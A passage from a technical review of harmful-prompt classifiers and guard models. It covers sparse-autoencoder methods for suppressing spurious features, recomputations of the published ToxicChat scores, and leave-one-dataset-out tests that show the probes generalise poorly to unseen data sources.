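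The same caution applies to their test on sentence pairs, where neither model seemed to depend on the contrast between "always" and "never". Removing that pattern lowered the probability of the associated label by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which did pass. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of the relevant examples, so the test may have had too few texts. RoBERTa is a clearer case of a classifier that does not use an available cue. It barely reacted to three patterns that BERT relied on, although both had learned from the same data.

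The programs that detect the cues can also help correct a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to build a training set in which each cue was equally common among toxic and harmless comments, and retrained only BERT's final layer on it. Accuracy for the worst-scoring combination of label and identity group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with groups labelled by hand. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

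With another retraining method, the version that used UNMASK's cues was more accurate than the version that used the list of insults on harmless comments about all eight identity groups, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Weakening the link between group names and toxicity reduced wrongful flagging of people who mentioned their identity, but it also let through more abuse aimed at them.

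UNMASK can only find cues that can be written as a short program. Tone, topic and writing style usually can't, so researchers look for them in the embedding, for example with sparse autoencoders.

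## Finding and suppressing unintended features in embeddings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an embedding as a few active features, and a person or a language model can then try to work out what each feature responds to. Developers can train a classifier with a penalty for using features they know are unrelated to harm. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on toxic chat. The classifier improved clearly on messages from an unfamiliar source, but it still raised far too many false alarms for practical use. Other studies have mostly found SAEs better at exposing faults in training data than at classifying messages.

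### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs rest on the assumption that each concept has its own direction in the embedding and that any one text involves only a few of many possible concepts. An SAE learns a matrix W in which each column is the direction of one feature. W has many more columns than the embedding has dimensions.

The encoder multiplies an embedding x by each column and replaces negative results with zero, which gives every feature an activation. The decoder multiplies each direction by its activation and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding. Wu and colleagues use the same matrix for both steps:

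a = ReLU(xW)

x̂ = aWᵀ

Training needs no labels. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖a‖₁

The penalty drives most activations to zero, so the SAE has to rebuild each embedding from only a few features. A top-K SAE, which Wu and colleagues used, guarantees this by keeping only the K largest activations.

For example, if an embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the features' activations are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96. With K = 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding as 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (0.58, 0.77). The residual is the part it misses, (0.22, −0.17).

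Training produces features without labels, so researchers interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat the description as a hypothesis. A good description should predict whether the feature activates on new texts, including texts that merely resemble those that activate it.

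Some features never activate on a particular dataset. These "dead" features are a problem for moderation, because a labelled dataset is usually too small to train a large SAE from scratch, and an SAE trained on general text may have few features that suit the task.

### How Wu and colleagues identified unintended features

Wu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers, and took the hidden state at the last token of layer 16 as the embedding. Their SAE had 65,536 features, at most 20 of which could be active at once. They gathered about 711,000 queries from public collections of chatbot data and first trained the SAE on 90% of them, about 113 million tokens. On the data for the toxic chat task, 29,498 of the features, or 45%, were dead.

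They then trained the SAE further on the task data, with an extra loss that made the dead features reconstruct the residual left by the active ones. This reduced the number of dead features to 12,185 and the normalised reconstruction error from 0.45 to 0.23.

The next step was to decide which features were relevant to harm. In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini interpreted the features, although the method's name, self-regularization, refers to a language model interpreting its own features. GPT-4o-mini read the ten passages that most activated each feature, each passage at most 32 tokens long, and summarised what they shared. It could answer "Cannot Tell", and it checked each summary in a separate conversation. It then used a written safety rubric to rate the feature's relevance as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No".

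| What the strongest passages contain | Relevant to harm? |
|---|---|
| Requests for somebody's home address | Yes |
| Plans for theft or robbery | Yes |
| Luggage, weapons and bombs on aircraft | Yes |
| The word "According" | No |
| Household repairs, including uses for Crazy Glue | No |

These ratings look sensible, but the ten passages behind a rating can repeat each other. For the home-address feature, five of the ten are the same phrase, "can you help me find my boss's home", and the ten include only five different phrases. The paper also defines an unintended feature in two ways. The main text includes every feature with a clear meaning and a rating below "Yes", while the appendix includes only features rated below "Probably", so the choice of definition affects every feature that GPT-4o-mini considered probably relevant.

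The rating is based on a feature's meaning, not on whether it predicts the label, so the list includes both true shortcuts and irrelevant features that the classifier would never have used. It also omits some features that cause errors. For example, a feature for weapon names would count as relevant, so the classifier could still flag every message that mentions a weapon. The method would probably help more with accidental differences in wording, style and topic than with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

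### Subtracting features and penalising their use

Wu and colleagues suppress the unintended features in two ways. First they subtract them from the embedding. If W₋ contains the directions of the unintended features and a₋ their activations, the classifier receives

x₊ = x − a₋W₋ᵀ

The classifier is a logistic regression with weights θ. Its training loss has an added penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + β‖θW₋‖₁

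The penalty is β times the sum of |θ·w| over all unintended directions w. The logit changes by θ·w when the embedding moves one unit along w, so a feature has little influence on the score when |θ·w| is small.

In the earlier toy example, swearing shifted an embedding by (0.3, 0.2, −0.1). With the weights (2, 1, −1), this shift added 0.9 to the logit, so the penalty would be 0.9β. The weights (2, −1, 4) would reduce the penalty to zero, because 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. The classifier could still use all three numbers, but swearing would no longer affect its score. A developer can't achieve this by deleting a single number from the embedding.

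A more familiar method, from fairness research, penalizes the covariance between an unwanted feature and the classifier's output. Wu and colleagues rejected it because most SAE features are rare. If a feature is active in 1% of texts, estimating its average strength to within a tenth of a standard deviation, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.1)² / 0.01 = 38,416 texts. The penalty on θ avoids this problem because it depends only on the classifier's weights and the feature directions.

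They trained the classifier on HH-RLHF, a collection of chatbot conversations released by Anthropic, and tested it on 2,853 messages from ToxicChat. The scores are averages over six random seeds.

| Method | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B asked for a verdict | 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B asked to reason first | 33.7 |
| Logistic regression with early stopping | 41.0 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 42.7 |
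| The same, with spectral regularization (best baseline) | 44.8 |
| Subtraction without the new penalty | 40.8 |
| Subtraction and penalty, SAE not adapted to the task | 49.5 |
| Subtraction and penalty, SAE adapted to the task | 50.4 |

Subtraction alone did no better than early stopping, which keeps the version of the classifier that did best on held-out training data, so nearly all of the gain depends on the penalty.

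Wu and colleagues explain that the features left in the embedding can still reveal the ones they subtracted. An employer might delete the applicant's sex from a job application, for example, but the name Alice would give it away. There are also more mechanical reasons why traces of a feature survive subtraction:

- A top-K SAE treats every feature below the cut-off as inactive. In the two-number example, suppose the direction (1, 0) is unintended. Its activation of 0.8 is not the largest, so there is nothing to subtract, yet a classifier can still read 0.8 directly from the embedding.
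- Subtraction leaves the residual untouched. In tests on prompts about biological weapons, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, found that a classifier trained on the residual alone did about as well as one trained on the features. They suspect that the SAE underestimates each activation and so leaves a remnant of every feature behind.
- SAEs sometimes split one concept across several features or merge it into a more specialised one. An inactive feature is therefore no proof that the concept is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

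The penalty limits how strongly the classifier responds to the unintended direction, so it reduces the effect of any of these traces that lie along that direction. It has less effect on a correlated cue that lies in a different direction. If the name Alice and the applicant's sex had perpendicular directions, a penalty on sex would not stop the classifier from using the name, unless the name was also on the list.

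Adapting the SAE to the task mattered much less than the penalty. The adaptation roughly halved the reconstruction error but added only 0.9 points of F1, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that an SAE will be useful. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes the same point about newer SAE designs.

### Checking the reported scores

The published description of the test data cannot be right. Wu and colleagues state that 7.33% of the 2,853 messages are toxic, which would be 209 messages. We can check this because accuracy and F1 together determine how many toxic messages a classifier caught. With n messages and accuracy A, the number of errors is E = n(1 − A). Since F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + E), where TP is the number of toxic messages caught,

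TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

The full method has an accuracy of 75.62%, which means 696 errors, and an F1 of 50.38%. These figures imply that the classifier caught about 353 toxic messages. With only 209 toxic messages to catch, F1 at that accuracy could not exceed 37.5%, even if the classifier caught them all.

*Granite Guardian* (2024) counts 362 of the 2,853 messages (12.7%) as harmful, meaning that they have the toxicity label, the jailbreak label, or both. *WildGuard* (2024) confirms that the 2,853 are the hand-labelled messages in ToxicChat's test half. The figure of 7.33% is probably the toxic share of the whole dataset, which includes thousands of messages that an automatic filter marked as harmless. The error seems to be only in the description, and the reported scores are possible with 362 harmful messages.

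The last two columns below are calculations from the published averages, not figures from the paper, and they are approximate.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Harmful messages caught, of 362 | Harmless messages flagged, of 2,491 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 87.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B asked to reason first | 89.4% | 33.7 | 80 | 20 |
| Early stopping | 66.6% | 41.0 | 330 | 920 |
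| Spectral regularization | 69.6% | 44.8 | 350 | 860 |
| Subtraction and penalty | 75.6% | 50.4 | 350 | 690 |

These counts support the main claim. Changing only the threshold would have improved one count and worsened the other. The full method did better than early stopping on both, so it must have ranked the messages better. It caught about as many harmful messages as spectral regularization, with roughly 170 fewer false alarms.

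The counts also show that the classifier remained weak. About two thirds of its flags were wrong, and it flagged 28% of the harmless messages. The test excludes the easiest harmless messages, which the filter had removed. Even if the classifier had flagged none of them, its false positive rate on the full test half would have been about 15%. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Wu and colleagues report no AUC or precision-recall curve to show how many harmful messages the classifier would then miss.

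Researchers still compare guard models on the same 2,853 messages, as in *ExpGuard* (2026). An F1 of 50.4 is low even compared with the score of about 70 that Islam and colleagues got without training on ToxicChat. The penalty therefore improved a weak classifier and may do less for a strong one that relies on fewer shortcuts.

### What might explain the improvement

HH-RLHF suits this method unusually well because each label comes from a different subset of the conversations. Wu and colleagues took the harmless examples from the Helpfulness subset and the toxic ones from the Red-Team subset, in which people tried to provoke bad answers. Any difference in style or topic between the subsets therefore predicts the label, as in Wang and colleagues' training data.

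The gains were smaller on tasks without this confound. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, using only the Helpfulness subset. The full method scored 72.4, one point above the best baseline. On a small medical dataset it gained three points, but the scores varied by about six points between seeds. Three tasks are too few to prove that the confound explains the difference.

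The penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to the features' meanings. After adaptation, about 53,000 of the SAE's features were active on the training data, while Mistral's embedding has only 4,096 dimensions. Wu and colleagues don't report how many features they classified as unintended. If there were tens of thousands, no useful set of weights could be perpendicular to all of them. The penalty would then shrink the weights in nearly every direction, partly like an ordinary penalty on large weights.

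Two of the baselines are ordinary penalties of this kind, and both scored well below the full method. The two penalties are nearly the same, because the spectral norm of a single row of weights is its length. One scored 42.7 and the other 44.8, so the strength of the penalty, or chance, can account for a difference of about two points. The full method's lead of 5.6 points over the better baseline is harder to explain this way.

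Wu and colleagues did not test whether penalising the same number of randomly chosen features would work equally well. If it did, GPT-4o-mini's judgements would have contributed nothing. The results show that the penalty works, but not how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right features.

They also tested only one language model. When predicting preferences, the method helped at all four layers they tried and across a wide range of penalty strengths β, so the improvement is less likely to be due to a lucky choice of layer or β. They did not repeat these checks on toxic chat.

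### Training a classifier on the features themselves

Wu and colleagues train the classifier on an ordinary embedding and use the SAE only to choose which directions the classifier should avoid. Another approach is to train the classifier on the SAE's activations, so that each weight applies to an interpretable feature. One might also expect this classifier to generalise better, since a few meaningful features offer fewer accidental cues than thousands of embedding dimensions that each mix several features.

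Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported mildly encouraging results for SAE features in October 2024. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about biological weapons and tested them on several other sets, including one written by people. On the synthetic sets, SAE features did as well as ordinary embeddings or slightly better if the classifier used each feature's highest activation in the prompt. On the human-written prompts, ordinary embeddings did slightly better than features from a million-feature SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues concluded that ordinary embeddings were a strong baseline and might be preferable where performance matters most.

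Later work has been less favourable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 classification datasets, mainly with embeddings from Gemma 2 9B. The baseline was the test score of whichever ordinary method did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when training examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training data, they often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression.

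Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Bricken and colleagues had found an advantage for SAE probes. In the Anthropic tests, the ordinary probe took each embedding number's highest value across all tokens. This works well for SAE features, which tend to have individual meanings, but poorly for the individual numbers in an embedding. On 60 datasets, SAE probes that used the highest activation beat an ordinary last-token probe 19.6% of the time. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary method could also use a learned weighted average over the tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues also conclude that the choice of baseline matters in this dispute, but caution that studies differ in their models, data and ways of choosing features too.

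The closest comparison to toxic chat detection is a March 2025 study of probes for harmful requests by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained the probes on about 4,000 examples, with harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary ones from Alpaca. Some harmless examples contained a harmful text inside a harmless task, such as counting its words, so a probe could not succeed merely by reacting to dangerous words. The new test data came from other collections and used jailbreak templates and harmless tasks absent from the training data.

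An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. No single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature separated even the training examples well. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructed embeddings instead of the originals, the AUC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data, or by 0.039 with the adapted SAE. A small reconstruction error can therefore remove information that matters mainly when the data change.

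Shortcuts explain only some of the poor generalisation. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance in each of three tasks, then removed the least relevant. Keeping only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised AUC on changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the change of data had lowered it. The paper's account of the third task contradicts itself. In one task, even the most relevant feature failed, because it recognised the English phrase "living room" but not its French translation.

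This evidence counts against replacing an embedding with SAE features, but it does not refute Wu and colleagues' method. Their penalised classifier keeps nearly all of the information in the embedding, including what the SAE failed to represent. If the SAE has no feature for an important kind of harm, the classifier can still use information about that harm, while an SAE probe cannot. But if the SAE has no feature for a shortcut, the penalty may not affect that shortcut.

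Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned ordinary probe to predict a known label, and training an SAE when a large vocabulary of features would help researchers discover something they had not thought to test.

### Finding faults in the training data

SAEs have been most convincing as a tool for inspecting data. Researchers usually compare each feature's average activation on toxic and harmless examples, then read the texts that activate the features with the largest differences. They don't need to suspect a particular cue beforehand.

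Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for telling HarmBench from Alpaca seemed to detect question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. Tasawong and colleagues had found the same cue in WildGuard's training data by counting words. Smith and colleagues also found differences in formatting, such as text that ended in brackets, and made the formatting uniform before training the probes.

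The SAE therefore contributed to the ordinary probe's AUC of 0.999, since the probe might otherwise have learned these cues. This result also makes the failures that Wang and colleagues found look less like an inherent weakness of linear probes. Both groups took harmless text from Alpaca, but only Smith and colleagues cleaned up the formatting and trained on harmless examples with dangerous content. Their new harmful and harmless examples still came partly from different collections, so differences between sources could explain some of the probe's success.

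Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then showed that finding this fault didn't require an SAE. When they ran an ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Smith and colleagues accept that a simpler method might have found their cues too, but doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

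In the Anthropic data, one SAE feature responded to instructions about academic formatting and pushed the classifier strongly towards a harmless verdict. It was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic sets, most of them harmless. When Bricken and colleagues varied these instructions, scores changed sharply for both the classifier trained on SAE features and the one trained on ordinary embeddings, which confirmed that both used this shortcut.

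Removing the feature and retraining the classifier lowered its performance on most of the synthetic test sets but left it about the same on the human-written one. Several of the synthetic sets contained the same accidental pattern, so using it improved a classifier's scores on them. A developer who relied on those sets would have put the feature back.

### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues' penalty applies to a simple classifier on top of an unchanged language model. Fine-tuning a guard model also changes the language model, which could learn to represent an unwanted cue in a new way. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes a method for this case. Researchers use an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, to choose the directions of unwanted concepts. They remove these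 directions from the hidden states during fine-tuning, which also stops the training updates from passing through them. The finished model runs without this removal.

They tested the method on small artificial tasks in which a misleading cue agreed with the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar and ignore stereotypes about professions. On test data where the cue pointed to the wrong answer, the method raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Reweighting the training examples could not have achieved this, because none of them had a cue that conflicted with the right answer.

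In a separate experiment on preventing harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on insecure code, blocking directions that researchers had chosen by meaning worked better than blocking random ones. The toxic chat study lacked this comparison with random directions, though the experiment used a different method and addressed a different problem. The blocking method failed on a task that required telling two similar grammatical questions apart, because the researchers could not isolate suitable features. The model may also get around the blocked directions or learn a different shortcut. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a guard model.

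### Choosing new training examples

SAE features can also show what is missing from a training set. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, used them to create new examples for toxicity detection and three other tasks. They began with a small training set and a larger reference collection, then proceeded in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini rated which SAE features were relevant to toxicity.
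2. The researchers listed the relevant features that were active somewhere in the reference collection but nowhere in the training set.
3. For each missing feature, a language model wrote several texts from the feature's description. The researchers kept one text that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly.
4. The language model used this pair as a guide to write more examples, and the researchers kept those with a high enough activation.

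Feature activation coverage is the share of the reference collection's relevant features that also appear in the training data. Across the training sets compared, it had a 0.95 correlation with the area under the precision-recall curve. Covering more of the missing features improved the classifier, while adding more examples for the same features helped only a little.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the new examples raised the area from 39.0 to 62.6. A full dataset labelled by people gave 49.6, and the best of seven other methods for generating data gave 58.8. The lead over that method is uncertain because scores varied by about four points between runs. A second comparison in the same paper also starts from 39.0 but reaches only 49.1, perhaps because the examples were generated with different settings. That score would put the method about level with the human-labelled data and behind the best alternative.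 Mistral improved from 27.7 to 47.2 and Qwen2 from 51.4 to 68.2 when the researchers trained them on data created with Llama's features.

This approach makes shortcuts less useful only indirectly. A classifier trained on harmful requests about many subjects has more legitimate cues to use, and in the earlier calculation a second content cue outweighed a misleading phrase. But the method does not identify misleading phrases or remove their correlation with the label.

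The method also depends on what a language model classifies as toxic. GPT-4o-mini again rejected the word "According", but it classified requests for help with cheating on a school test as toxic. Many moderation policies would allow such requests, but a classifier trained on the generated examples would learn to flag them.

The generated examples could introduce their own shortcut. If most of them are harmful and one language model wrote them all, that model's style will predict the toxic label. Adding harmless examples from the same generator, on similar subjects and in the same format, would remove most of that cue.

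## Testing on data sources the classifier has never seen

Developers usually test a classifier by randomly splitting their labelled messages, training it on most of them and scoring it on the rest. Both parts come from the same sources and share the same accidental cues, so a classifier that relies on those cues still gets a high score.

The problem is worst when every message from a source has the same label, because any cue that identifies the source then also identifies the label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets. Several contain only malicious prompts, and others only harmless ones. A program could score each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, without reading the prompt itself. Based on the dataset sizes and labels that Fomin lists, this program would be right about 90% of the time on a random split, with an AUC of about 0.97.

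### Leave-one-dataset-out testing, step by step

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes this advantage. Researchers who train models to work on new kinds of data have long used the same idea with whole domains in place of datasets. With K datasets, the procedure is:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train the classifier on the other K − 1 datasets.
3. Score every message in the dataset that was set aside.
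4. Put that dataset back, set the next one aside and train a new classifier from scratch, until each dataset has been the test set once.
5. Compare the results with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the shuffled data into parts (usually five) and tests on each part in turn.

Closely related datasets have to be held out together. Fomin merged two collections of attempts to extract a password because both used the same instructions to the chatbot, which left 17 datasets to hold out. Even so, 10.5% of prompts were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless. Removing them would, if anything, have made the LODO results look worse compared with cross-validation.

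AUC compares malicious messages with harmless ones, so it can't be calculated for a dataset with only one label. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the held-out tests and calculated a single AUC. But those scores come from 17 classifiers, and a score of 0.6 from one may mean the same as 0.3 from another. These differences can lower the pooled AUC even if each classifier ranks the messages in its own test set well. In a later LODO study of 13 datasets, David and Fomin compared each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts. They still caution that the differences between methods are more reliable than the AUCs.

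### How far performance fell

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreak attempts and prompt injection as well as toxic chat. Only two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist entirely of plain harmful requests, and together they have 920 prompts.

The main classifier was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. In other words, the chance that a random malicious prompt scored below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The drop was at least as large for two smaller models:

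| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, not 16.5. Fomin chose each model's layer by its LODO accuracy, so the LODO scores are slightly inflated. Probes on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached a LODO accuracy of 83.0%, only slightly above the 81.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

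The averages hide large differences between datasets. For datasets with an official test set, the table also shows the probe's accuracy after training on other prompts from the same source.

| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
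| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 0% | – | 99.6% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 100% | – | 90.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 100% | – | 42.8% |

The probe probably relied on a source cue in the Enron test. Two of the other datasets contain emails, and nearly all the prompts in both are malicious. Without Enron's 10,000 harmless emails in the training data, the format of an email becomes a sign of malice, which would explain why the probe flagged 17% of ordinary business correspondence.

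Single-label datasets account for only part of the gap. Fomin also looked at five datasets with reasonable numbers of both labels, and accuracy on these was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation.

Shortcuts may not be the only reason for these drops, since a held-out dataset may also bring new subjects or different labelling rules. In Fomin's test of holding out whole categories, the probe caught 45% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when both were absent from training, down from 71% when only one was absent. Good results on a held-out dataset can therefore depend on having another dataset on similar subjects in the training data.

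Training on more varied data seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful collection at a time, and with Llama-3.1-8B these caught at best 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8% and 42.8%. The two studies used different classifiers and amounts of data, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Using a larger language model did not solve the problem, as Wang and colleagues' best probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught only 16.7% of AdvBench.

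Recall also depends on which token the probe reads. When Fomin's probe read the last token, after the markers that open the chatbot's turn, it caught 65.0% of HarmBench instead of 42.8%, but its recall on another malicious dataset fell from 71% to 29%. A developer cannot tell from cross-validation which token will work better on an unfamiliar source.

### Can the embedding reveal the source?

Fomin tested whether source cues were available to the probes by training a logistic regression to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was correct 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 89.1% with the ordinary embeddings that the main probe used. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be correct 5.6% of the time.

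A good embedding should distinguish a business email from a trivia question, so high accuracy at identifying the source doesn't prove a fault. It also doesn't show that the probe uses the source to decide what is malicious. To test whether it does, Fomin found the 16 directions most useful for identifying the source and measured how much of the probe's weight lay in them. The share was about 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions.

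Fomin then removed the 16 directions from every embedding and retrained the probe. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The change for individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. The directions that identify a source apparently also carry information about harm, since removing source cues alone should not have lowered accuracy. A developer therefore cannot simply delete these directions without also losing some of that information.

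### Coefficient retention

LODO also produces a separate set of classifier weights for each dataset left out. If a feature's weight collapses when one dataset is missing, the feature owed its influence to that dataset. Fomin measures this with coefficient retention:

r = minᵢ w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w

Here w is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 in the full classifier and there are three datasets:

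| Dataset left out | Weight | Ratio to full weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.84 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The lowest ratio is 0.10, so r = 0.1. The feature kept its weight when the classifier was trained without A or B, but lost nine tenths of it when the classifier was trained without C. A negative ratio would mean that the feature indicated malice in one classifier and harmlessness in the other.

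Fomin applied the measure to the 50 SAE features with the largest weights and called a feature a shortcut if r was below 0.5. By that definition, 28% of the features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also rises from 25% for the top 20 features to 43% for the top 200. The percentages are useful for comparing models tested in the same way, but they do not measure how much of what a classifier has learned is spurious.

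Fomin divides the 14 Llama shortcuts into two groups. Eight were active about as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, so a developer who only counted occurrences would have thought they were good evidence of harm. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out. The division is also sensitive to the cut-off, since raising it from 1.5 to 2 leaves only one feature in the second group.

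A feature with a low r can still be relevant to harm. If only one dataset contains requests about poisons, a feature for poisons will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even though it would be relevant under any policy on dangerous advice. A feature can also have a high r without being relevant to harm. In several safety datasets, harmless prompts are questions more often than harmful ones are, so a feature for question marks could keep its weight whichever dataset is left out. Retention only detects dependence on one source, so somebody still has to read the texts that activate a feature to judge whether it is relevant.

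Fomin also uses r to adjust explanations of individual verdicts. A feature's contribution to the score is normally its activation times its weight, and Fomin multiplies this by r. If a feature had an activation of 2, a weight of 0.8 and an r of 0.1, its contribution would drop from 1.6 to 0.16. The adjustment changed the list of the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. Nobody has tested whether moderators find the new lists more helpful.

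### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven interventions, most of them standard methods for making a classifier work across domains. Six were on Llama-3.1-8B and the last was on Gemma-3-27B.

| Intervention | Change under LODO |
|---|---|
| Train a network to predict the label while keeping a second network from guessing the source | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 points |
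| Weight prompts so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 points |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 points |
| Weight prompts so that every attack category counts equally | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 points |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 points |

None of the methods comes close to closing a gap of eight points or more. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and balancing the classes added little because the original probe already did so. The weighting methods could also do little about single-label sources. If every prompt from a source is malicious, the source predicts the label perfectly however the prompts are weighted.

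In a more direct test, Fomin removed all the identified shortcuts from a Llama probe trained on SAE features. The mean AUC on held-out datasets with both labels fell by 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. One dataset improved by 2.8 points and another got worse by 2.4. Fomin concludes that other features made up for the missing ones, and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

The null result is informative because the test was generous. Fomin chose the shortcuts with the help of weights from every dataset, including those later held out, and removing them still did not help. But it concerns a few features of an SAE probe that was weaker than the ordinary one, with a pooled LODO AUC of 0.838 against 0.912. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) also finds that SAE probes generalise substantially worse than probes on raw activations,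 and reports that SAEs often develop shortcut features of their own when concepts occur together. Some of the 14 shortcuts may therefore be faults of the SAE that the ordinary probe doesn't share. (On Gemma the order was reversed, and the SAE probe had the higher LODO accuracy, 76.2% against 68.3%.)

### Why a penalty helped on ToxicChat

Wu and colleagues also targeted unwanted SAE features. Their penalty on the classifier's weights helped on ToxicChat, but subtracting the features without the penalty did not. Fomin, who did not try a penalty, also found that deleting unwanted features did not help.

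| | Wu and colleagues | Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| Features targeted | Unrelated to harm, as judged by GPT-4o-mini | Weight depends on one dataset |
| Classifier input | Ordinary embeddings | SAE features |
| Action | Subtraction and a penalty on weights | Deletion |
| Training data | Two sources, each with one label | Many sources, some with both labels |
| Test | F1 on ToxicChat | Mean AUC on held-out datasets with both labels |
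| Change | 41.0 to 50.4 | 0.867 to 0.866 |

The penalty may work better partly because it also limits the traces of a feature that deletion leaves behind. But the choice of directions matters too. When Fomin removed 16 directions from the embeddings, the probe could no longer respond along them, just as if they had an infinitely strong penalty, yet accuracy fell. Those directions were good at identifying sources, and a collection of harmful requests is identifiable partly by its harmful content. GPT-4o-mini chose features by meaning, so it was more likely to spare that content.

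The training data may matter just as much. Wu and colleagues trained on two sources, each with only one label, so ignoring style could help a classifier a lot. Fomin's larger mix contains many cues typical of individual sources, so a classifier can still use others after a few are suppressed.

One experiment could separate these explanations. It would train the same classifier on the same ordinary embeddings and vary three things independently:

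- the features, chosen by meaning, by low retention or at random, with equal numbers of each;
- the action, either deletion or a penalty on weights;
- the training data, either two single-label sources or a broad mix.

The researchers would test each version on several held-out datasets, including ToxicChat, and would choose the features and penalty strength using only the training datasets. If penalising random features worked as well as the other versions, the benefit would be ordinary regularisation. If the penalty helped only when the training data came from two sources with one label each, it would mainly be correcting for badly assembled data. The best evidence that identifying shortcuts is worth the effort would be a clear advantage from penalising features chosen by meaning, on both kinds of training data.

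### Probes, guard models and judges on harmful requests

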